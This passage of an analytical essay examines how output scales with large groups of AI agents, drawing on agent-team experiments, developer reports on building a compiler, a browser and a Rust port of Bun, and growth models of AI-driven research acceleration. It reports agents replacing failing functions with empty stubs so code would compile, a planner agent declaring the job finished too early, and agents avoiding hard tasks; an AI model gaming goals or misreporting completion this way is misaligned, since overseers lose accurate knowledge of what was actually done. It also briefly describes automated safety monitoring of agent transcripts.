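If a large collective works as many small teams, these experiments are a fair guide to what happens inside each team, but they provide no evidence about what happens between teams. None of them had one group of agents depend on another group's results, compete with it for chips, or find out after a month that the other group had solved the same problem.

Extending the fitted curves doesn't fill the gap. Kim's formula would give a thousand agents about 400,000 turns per task, or 400 each, which only shows that a thousand agents shouldn't be connected that way. Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the results of teams of thirty from teams of five or fewer, with average errors of 5 to 12 percent. That is impressive, but the larger teams were answering the same questions in the same format.

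Short tasks probably exaggerate how redundant agents are. Thirty agents given the same exam question can differ only in how they answer it. Copies of an AI researcher would run different experiments and see different results, and after a week their working contexts might have little in common. Exam questions can't test whether this would make their judgment more independent or whether their shared weights would still lead them to the same conclusions.

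These experiments are more likely to make coordination look too easy than too hard. Mieczkowski's agents had a complete list of functions and tests that immediately showed whether each one worked. Kim's benchmarks also had scorable answers. A research team often has neither a complete list of tasks nor such a clear way to check its work. The experiments also leave out long waits for training runs, so they provide little evidence about the serial dependence that AI researchers consider most important.

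The experiments measured success, speed, token use and the variety of answers. None tested whether a large team of agents produces more original ideas than a small one, so they provide no evidence on the dispute about disruptive science.

The experiments support the firmest conclusions about large groups when work is hard to divide. If five agents gain almost nothing on a chain of sixteen dependent steps, five thousand will gain almost nothing either. When work divides easily, the experiments don't establish how much large groups would gain, because the consistency penalty in Gunther's formula is hard to estimate from small teams.

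## Field reports from large groups of AI agents

Developers have run larger groups of agents than the experimenters did, on jobs that lasted days or weeks. In 2026, three developers described what went wrong and how they fixed it.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents build a web browser from scratch, and he adds detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) reports on translating Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

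| Project | Agents at once | Duration | Code written | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 |
| Cursor's browser | Several hundred | About a week | Over 1 million lines | Trillions of tokens |
| Bun in Rust | Up to 64 | 11 days | About 1 million lines | About $165,000 |

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Cursor's first groups had no leader. Every agent looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To edit the file, an agent had to take a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time. Agents sometimes held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. If waiting for the file was the only thing that slowed the agents down, Gunther's formula gives a contention α of between 0.30 and 0.47,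 and with those values a thousand agents would do the work of fewer than four.

Carlini's 16 agents had no leader either, but each task had its own lock file, so agents blocked each other only when they tried to take the same task. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves.

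The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it is one giant program to compile. All 16 fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, so they were no more use than one agent. Carlini got around this with GCC, an established C compiler. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in the files the new compiler had compiled. This let agents look for different bugs in different files, although some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together.

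Carlini split one task into many without changing the number of agents, but he could do this only because GCC, an existing compiler, already did what the agents' compiler was meant to do. A laboratory looking for a better way to train models has no finished method to stand in for the parts it hasn't built yet.

Sumner's agents interfered with each other's work within about two minutes. They shared one working folder, and one agent ran a command that set aside everybody's unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third command wiped them out. Sumner banned these commands, along with slow ones like compiling. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner later split the work across four copies, with 16 agents on each. Before the workflow could check for errors, agents had to untangle modules that depended on each other in circles. The workflow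 then compiled each module once, saved the list of about 16,000 errors and divided it among the agents by file.

Cursor had a similar problem when hundreds of agents compiled the browser at once and overloaded the disk. In a later run, the program was divided into many self-contained parts. The agents spent far less time compiling and, according to Lin, worked several times as fast. Some of the waiting in large groups therefore comes from tools designed for one programmer at a time, not from the size of the group.

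Checking the work created queues too. Cursor added an agent to inspect and merge everything the others produced, but hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, so Lin removed it. When every change had to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it. Cursor instead let small errors through and relied on other agents to repair them soon afterwards, which kept the number of errors small and roughly constant.

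That tradeoff suits code, where a compiler catches a typo in seconds. A false research result may look just like a true one, so other agents could build on it for weeks.

### Small, safe changes

Lin reports that agents in Cursor's leaderless groups also avoided difficult tasks and made "small, safe changes instead". No agent took responsibility for the hard problems, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

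Lin's remedy was a hierarchy. In the final version, a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and sends a single report to the planner that asked for it. An earlier version put one agent in charge of planning, assigning, reviewing and merging. That agent stopped handing out work and declared the job finished too early, apparently because it had too much to do.

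This only loosely resembles the claim that large human teams do more conservative work. Wu, Wang and Evans measured how later scientists cited finished papers, while Lin watched which programming tasks agents chose. Lin doesn't describe how a leaderless group of three behaved, so the cause may have been the lack of a leader rather than the number of agents. The wording of instructions also made a difference. Planners told to create "many tasks" created only a few, but became more ambitious when Lin asked for 20 to 100.

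Cursor's hierarchy also conflicts with the evidence about people, since Xu, Wu and Evans found more novel work in flatter teams. Both results could hold, because the hierarchy got agents to finish hard tasks that somebody had already set, which is different from having a new idea. The first version of the browser even had a design that could never have grown into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions, which the agents had followed faithfully.

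### How much did the extra agents add?

None of the three developers reports running the same job with fewer agents, so their accounts can't be used to estimate β, the exponent that links output to team size. Cursor wanted to learn whether ten times the computing power would bring ten times the meaningful output. Lin concludes that the system offers "linear scaling of token throughput", which means that twice as many agents generate about twice as much text. That could be true even if half the agents were rewriting the other half's work. The peak of about 1,000 commits an hour has the same weakness as the commit counts in studies of GitHub.

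The finished products are more informative. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026), and Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that the company never meant it for real use. The compiler can build Linux and passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. He took it as a sign that AI automates writing software and so makes design more important.

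Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining faults and mostly failed, because new features kept breaking old ones. He thinks the project nearly reached the limit of what the model could do. Earlier models in the series could not build a compiler that handled large real programs. More copies of the same model might not have helped, since they would all have had the same limit.

Bun's Rust version is the best evidence that a large group of agents can finish something useful. It passed the whole existing test suite on every platform, and Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its coding tool. Willison found the new Bun's version number in his own installation of Claude Code before that version was released. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That estimate compares agents with people, so it doesn't show how long eight agents would have taken.

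The record of Bun's changes suggests that translating code is easier to divide among agents than getting it to work. Agents added about 800,000 lines, most of the new code, on 4 May, but none of it worked yet, and they needed until 14 May to make it pass the tests. The translation of 1,448 files could be divided almost perfectly because every file had an original to copy. Getting the program to compile and run was harder to divide because one fault can hide the next. Doubling the number of agents could have saved at most half a day on the initial translation. Some of the later ten days also went on disk problems and crashes, so they don't precisely measure how much of the work had to be done in sequence.

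All three accounts come from companies that sell AI models or tools built on them, and companies have less reason to write about agents that produce nothing. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that evidence about automated AI research in general depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The descriptions of what stalled are probably more reliable than the claims of success, because the companies had little to gain from inventing failures.

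### Who reads a million lines?

One person reading 500 lines an hour would need 50 working weeks to get through a million lines of the new Bun code. Sumner thought three engineers would need that long to do the rewrite by hand, so full human review would have removed most of the gain in speed.

Sumner read parts of the code and relied on Bun's test suite and review by agents for the rest. The test suite had more than a million individual checks, and it worked on both versions of the program because it was written in a third language, TypeScript. During the work on compiler errors, the 64 agents formed 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent fixed the code, two looked for faults and one applied the corrections, so half of the agents only reviewed.

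The reviewers ran the same model as the author, but they saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found real faults, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. At least 19 new bugs still got past the reviewers and the tests. Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. An author and two reviewers running the same model could easily all miss such a difference.

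A person also had to notice when agents misunderstood the goal. When they were told to get every module to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and rewriting the instructions.

Other projects lack such a thorough test suite. Cursor's agents spent more than three weeks replacing the interface toolkit in the company's own editor. When Lin described the result, it had passed early automatic checks but still needed careful review.

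Code output at Anthropic has grown about eightfold, and human code review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder cautions that the eightfold figure overstates the real gain. Code adds nothing to a product while it waits for review, and a company that doubles its agents without adding reviewers will mainly have more code waiting.

Anthropic's safety monitoring figures suggest how little of the agents' activity people can review. Mint reports that an automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand. These numbers imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in a million or fewer through this system. The monitoring is for dangerous behaviour, not weak research,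 so the figures don't count people who read agents' results as part of their own work.

### Agents that do research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, offers the broadest view of agents doing research at one company. It includes the same monitoring figures, with 30,000 agents at work at any one time, and reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks.

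Neither the 26 percent nor the number of agents shows how much less Anthropic would discover with a tenth as many.

Anthropic's nine automated alignment researchers, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, are a smaller but clearer case. They worked on a single safety problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Each method's score was the share of the gap between poor and ideal training that it closed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap and two human researchers closed 23 percent. According to a blog post by the agency Winsome Marketing, Anthropic cautioned that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the findings did not carry over cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

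The result shows that a group of agents can do well on a research problem with a clear score. The comparison was with people, so it's unclear whether nine agents did much better than one would have.

Anthropic gave the nine agents different starting points because it expected them to pursue much the same ideas otherwise. In similar work, independent reruns converged without any discussion between them. The similarity must therefore have come from the model, the task or the instructions, and stopping agents from talking would not remove it.

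Different starting points should help at the beginning, when nine agents would otherwise test the same favourite idea. They may help less later, because agents that are all trying to raise the same score, and can see which method is ahead, have good reason to move towards it. This wastes no effort if that method is the best one, but it leaves no agent working on an alternative if the method later fails on a larger model.

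Carlini's agents needed nobody to stop them from duplicating each other's work while there were still failing tests, because each failing test was a separate task that somebody had already defined. The alignment researchers had a score that measured how well an idea had done, but no list of ideas left to try. People can write nine different starting points in an afternoon, but thirty thousand agents on one research problem would need far more, and each starting point would have to lead to work that other agents were not already doing.

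## Growth models: what the number of researchers does to the pace of progress

A laboratory that can't find enough different tasks for its agents gains less from each agent it adds. Growth economists express this loss as an exponent, λ, which describes how much progress speeds up when a whole field or industry adds researchers.

Most forecasts of AI progress build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out in a form equivalent to

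rate of progress = k × L^λ × A^(1-d).

L is the number of researchers working at one time, A is the level of technology they have reached, and k is the productivity of each researcher. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make progress less than twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent d represents "fishing out", in which people find the easy ideas first and later ideas take more work. Economists usually write d as β, but the GitHub studies use β for a different exponent.

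The λ penalty applies when researchers work at the same time, and the d penalty applies when they work later, after technology has advanced and new ideas are harder to find. Ten researchers who work for a century and a thousand who work for one year both put in 1,000 years of labour. If λ is 0.5, the ten produce ten times as much useful research in those years. But at any given level of technology, the d penalty is the same for both groups, so the next idea is equally hard to find.

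Suppose that d is 1, the number of researchers stays constant and technology takes a year to double. The next doubling takes two years, and the one after that takes four. With a hundred times as many researchers and a λ of 0.5, the same three doublings take about 5, 10 and 21 weeks. The extra researchers make every doubling ten times as fast, but each still takes twice as long as the one before.

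The table shows how much faster progress goes when the number of researchers rises and technology starts from the same level.

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 178 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

### More copies or faster copies

The λ penalty does not apply to researchers who think and experiment a hundred times faster. They do a century of work in a year, in the usual order and with no extra colleagues to coordinate with, so progress is a hundred times faster whatever the value of λ. Ideas still get harder to find, but these researchers reach the hard ones a hundred times sooner.

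An operator can often choose between running more AI researchers and running faster ones. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a future AI researcher that runs at 50 times human speed on about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, or at human speed on a fifth of a chip. Ten chips could run one fast copy or fifty human-speed copies. If λ is 0.5, a company that multiplies its workforce by 50 speeds up progress about sevenfold, while one that makes its existing workforce 50 times faster speeds it up fiftyfold. Slower copies use chips somewhat more efficiently, so ten chips might run more than fifty of them, but the company would need 2,500 times its original number of human-speed researchers to match the fast workforce.

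This advantage depends on experiments speeding up too. If researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs that take as long as before, their work speeds up less than twofold under Amdahl's law, however fast they think. They could use the waiting time to plan better experiments or learn more from small ones, but the formula doesn't measure how much that would help.

Jones's equation also treats number and ability as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. According to the equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. A lower λ raises the number of students needed but doesn't change that conclusion. The equation is more believable for copies that can already do the work than for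 less able copies that might compensate with numbers.

### Where the values of λ come from

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 3/4. Greenblatt and Lifland, on the AI Futures Project's blog, use 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose these values, rather than estimating them from data, to allow for a penalty that worsens with size.

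The growth record can't supply λ by itself. When technology and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, the equation requires that

λ/d = growth rate of technology / growth rate of researchers.

If the number of researchers grows by 10 percent a year and technology by 5 percent, the ratio of λ to d is one half. That fits λ = 0.25 and d = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and d = 1, or λ = 1 and d = 2. If the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would be about 3 times faster with the first pair, 10 times faster with the second and 100 times faster with the third.

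If the workforce went back to growing by 10 percent a year after the jump, technology would eventually be ten times as advanced as it would have been without it, under any of the three pairs. The ratio determines the size of this gain, and λ determines how soon most of it arrives.

Tadepalli derives a version of this result, and so do Cunningham and colleagues. The result is also why we can't estimate λ from the fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors found.

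### What the ratio says about an explosion

The ratio matters a great deal once AI systems do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could then overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If A measures how much research an AI system can do per chip, the number of AI researchers is the number of chips times A. Ord shows that, with a fixed number of chips, the rate of progress becomes proportional to A^(1+λ-d). Growth keeps accelerating if λ is greater than d, that is, if the ratio is above 1. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since nothing in the equation makes the researchers more intelligent.

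Tadepalli collects published estimates of the ratio. Their central values are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, while Forethought's 2025 article gives a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. These numbers are ratios, not values of λ, so 1.07 doesn't mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

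The choice of λ still affects the timing. The ratio is 1.2 if λ is 0.9 and d is 0.75, but also if λ is 0.3 and d is 0.25. Suppose that AI systems already do all the research, the number of chips is fixed and efficiency is now doubling every year. The equation then predicts infinite efficiency in just under 10 years with the higher λ and in about 29 years with the lower one. As Ord says, probably nobody in the field expects efficiency to become infinite, because something the equation leaves out will prevent it. But a forecaster who knew only the ratio could be wrong about the timescale by a factor of three.

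The ratio is uncertain partly because people disagree about what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year at leading laboratories, and compares that with efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year over a different period. Cunningham and colleagues would also count the chips that run both experiments and AI researchers, and would weight each input by its share of spending. They cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff and chips each made up half of research spending, inputs would have grown faster than efficiency, and Tadepalli's ratio would drop from 1.07 to about 0.9. The even split is invented, but the example shows how easily the ratio can cross the threshold.

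Tadepalli also separates the efficiency of AI researchers from the share of research tasks they can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to happen, because more copies can't help with a task that none of them can perform. In 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, both did in 49 percent, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which may be one of the most important limits.

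Cunningham and colleagues are more sceptical that acceleration is already self-sustaining. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They add that the effect has been growing, so the result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

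### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment instead of fitting a growth model. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power but different staff and different amounts of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody better than today's median researcher | Like a future leading AI company | Everyone world-class |

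AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its own time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so they argue that it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve very little but AutomatedCorp would hardly outpace NormalCorp has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

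AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, while SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's. With an exponent of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, each step changes output about threefold, so headcount doesn't tilt the comparison in AutomatedCorp's favour. Growth from 800 to 200,000 employees raises output tenfold in total, compared with about 48-fold if the exponent had stayed at 0.7.

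If the threefold gain from headcount and the fiftyfold gain in speed multiply, AutomatedCorp would be about 160 times as fast as NormalCorp, before allowing for its better researchers. The guess of twentyfold is much lower, perhaps because 200,000 fast researchers have to share the same chips that 4,000 people had.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might not match. People need time to start a project, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Losing the few best researchers may hurt a company more than gaining thousands of equally good ones helps it. Labour and chips may also work like land and water on a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little with a hundred times as much. They doubt that this last reason matters much, because AI research made progress while the computing power it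 used grew more than ten-millionfold over 12 years.

SlowCorp would also suffer because its methods evolved for companies with more labour per chip. A company that had always had few researchers and many chips would have developed different methods and lost less. AutomatedCorp would get no corresponding advantage, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much it would gain.

Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that somebody has already solved the problem of copies thinking too much alike, and this assumption matters more for large collectives. The experiments with agent teams suggest that the problem is hard to solve even with thirty copies. The comparison is useful for exposing inconsistent intuitions about extra labour, but it takes λ as an input and provides no evidence about its value.

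### A ceiling on useful researchers

In Jones's equation, additional researchers help less when λ is low, but they always speed up progress, and enough of them can make it arbitrarily fast. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast, completing ten years' worth in about five minutes.

Trammell instead models progress as limited by whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, carry it out simultaneously and combine the results. Examples of this technology include software that coordinates teams of agents and a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory in parallel without touching the real one.

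Suppose today's tools allow 10,000 copies to work usefully at once. With a λ of 0.5, going from 100 copies to 10,000 makes progress ten times faster. Going from 10,000 to a million would multiply the pace by ten again in the standard model, but in Trammell's it would add nothing until the tools improved.

Whether an explosion happens then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Suppose, to invent an example, that each round of AI progress multiplies the number of AI researchers by ten, but keeping the growth rate constant takes four times as many useful researchers because ideas get harder to find.

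In Trammell's first case, the ceiling rises at least tenfold per round, so it never becomes a constraint and the standard forecast holds. In his second, the ceiling rises more slowly than the number of researchers but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty, say sixfold. Growth still accelerates, though less quickly. In the third, the ceiling rises fourfold, just enough to offset the difficulty. Automation may then raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. By the same arithmetic, growth would slow down if the ceiling rose less than fourfold.

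Historical estimates are still somewhat useful in this model. If AI efficiency has grown more slowly than research inputs, there will be no explosion on fixed inputs, with or without a ceiling. If it has grown faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling can rise, which nobody has measured yet.

That measurement is hard to get from history. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the main constraint on progress. If so, past growth shows almost nothing about how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, and the limit could be ten thousand copies or ten billion. Trammell argues convincingly that some limit exists at any given moment, but gives much less reason to think that AI companies will reach it soon.

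### Feedback loops and unfinished tasks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster forecast. It models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

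Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. That answers the objection that progress will have to wait for people to do the last few tasks machines can't, but not Trammell's objection, which applies even when machines can do everything. A million AI systems that can design, run and interpret every experiment still need a million useful things to do at the same time. Faster automation would bring a company to Trammell's ceiling sooner.

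The two models are compatible, because some of the money and research in Davidson's loops could raise the ceiling on how many researchers can work at once. For example, an economy that automates chip design may get chips that finish the same training run sooner. Nobody has yet estimated how strongly research effort raises this ceiling, so the six-year figure shows what happens if the ceiling is never the limit.

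Ord identifies a related limit in the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. If each new AI system needs at least a month of training before it can help build its successor, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. Even if every generation improves by a larger factor than the last, twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it could reach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrank towards zero.

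### How agents could measure λ

Trammell suggests running his experiment on NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, which programmers already compete to make faster. Successively larger populations of agents would each work on it for the same length of time.

He warns that such a test has to separate the loss from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of ideas. Comparing groups over a fixed period mixes the two, because a larger group gets further and reaches harder ideas. In Jones's equation, the time needed to reach a given level of technology is proportional to 1/L^λ, whatever the value of d. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same target would therefore isolate λ. Suppose ten agents needed 40 hours to cut NanoGPT's training time by a tenth, and a thousand agents needed 4. A hundredfold increase in agents would then have made progress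 ten times faster, so λ would be 0.5 over that range.

The experimenters would also have to decide how to allocate chips. If the thousand agents shared the same chips as the ten, many would have to wait their turn, and the test would measure the effect of a chip shortage as well as of poor coordination. If every agent had its own chips, the test would show what happens when a company buys researchers and equipment together. Forecasters need both results, because an AI company that finds a way to run ten times as many copies on its existing chips doesn't gain ten times as much capacity for experiments.

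Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to tell these effects apart inside AI companies. A company could randomly give some teams more labour and others more computing power for experiments. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour than with human staff. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses would be weak evidence, but little other evidence is available at present.

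The history of NanoGPT's improvements could also help estimate λ. Many agents could have found the improvements at the same time if each would have worked without the ones before it, but not if most depended on earlier ones. But NanoGPT is an unusually convenient problem, with a clear score and short training runs, so a λ from that experiment would probably be too high for research that needs weeks to test an idea.

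### Evidence from whole scientific fields

Jones's equation describes whole fields, but most of the evidence on teams does not. An exception is *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), in which Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes many papers a year, its most-cited papers tend to stay at the top, and new papers are less likely to be disruptive. They suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and that so many new ideas compete that few get sustained attention.

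Part of this evidence uses the disruption index and shares its weaknesses. In a larger field, more papers will cite a focal paper's references without citing the paper itself, which pushes its score towards zero. Reference lists also became longer during the decades when fields grew, and longer lists lower scores too. The finding that top papers stay at the top doesn't depend on the index, so it is more secure. But citations measure attention, and a field can learn a great deal without replacing its most famous papers. Methods papers, for instance, may be cited for decades while the results obtained with those methods change completely.

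Even if large fields progress more slowly for their size, either exponent could explain it. Researchers may be overlooking one another's ideas, which would lower λ. Or large fields may be old ones whose best ideas have already been found, which is the effect of d. Chu and Evans give a reason to doubt that λ stays constant as a field grows, but their study can't be used to estimate it.

AI researchers might avoid some of this problem, since a copy can read far more papers in a day than a person, but they would also write far more. If every copy used the same rule to decide which papers deserve attention, the collective could settle on its favourites even sooner than human scientists do.

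### Which findings could change λ

An advantage that helps every researcher equally, at any group size, raises k but doesn't change λ. Working around the clock, for example, lets each copy do more in a day, but it helps the thousandth copy no more than the tenth. Starting a new copy with a colleague's working context is mostly the same kind of advantage, because it saves newcomers the time they would need to catch up but doesn't give them different work to do.

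A loss of output can change λ only if the loss per researcher varies with the size of the group. Easier communication can therefore change λ if members of a large collective would otherwise spend more of their time communicating than members of a small one. Better tools for dividing work and similarity between copies can also change it. In the Kish formula, with a correlation of 0.1, going from 10 workers to 100 raises the amount of independent evidence as if λ were 0.24, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it as if λ were 0.03. These figures apply to workers who all answer the same question, so they can't replace λ in a model of research, but they show how an exponent measured in a small group can be far too high for a large one.

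The GitHub studies come close to estimating λ. Gote and colleagues' results imply that a single software project's output grows as team size raised to a power between 0.66 and 0.80. This range includes Forethought's 3/4, but it is weak support because the studies counted changes to code rather than progress, and only within single projects. An AI company can start new projects when the old ones get crowded, which would raise λ, but its projects may duplicate one another, which would lower it.

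Most experiments with agent teams can't be used to estimate λ. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget among the agents, so each additional agent left less for the others. This tests how to organize a given amount of labour, whereas λ describes the effect of adding more. The tests with long chains of dependent functions are more relevant to Trammell's ceiling, because they show a point beyond which adding agents to a single project doesn't help.

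The dispute over whether small teams are more disruptive doesn't bear directly on λ either, because the equation includes the number of researchers but not how they are grouped. Team size would matter indirectly if organizing the same people differently led to faster progress, but a disruption score doesn't measure the speed of progress.

Reports that copies independently settle on the same strategies are more relevant, because this redundancy could grow with the number of copies even if they never communicate. An AI company could measure part of it by asking different numbers of copies what they would test next, without running the proposed experiments. If 100 copies proposed 60 different experiments and 1,000 copies proposed 240, a tenfold increase in copies would yield four times as many ideas, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.6. The true λ for that problem would probably be lower,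 because the additional ideas are likely to be less promising and someone would still have to combine the results.
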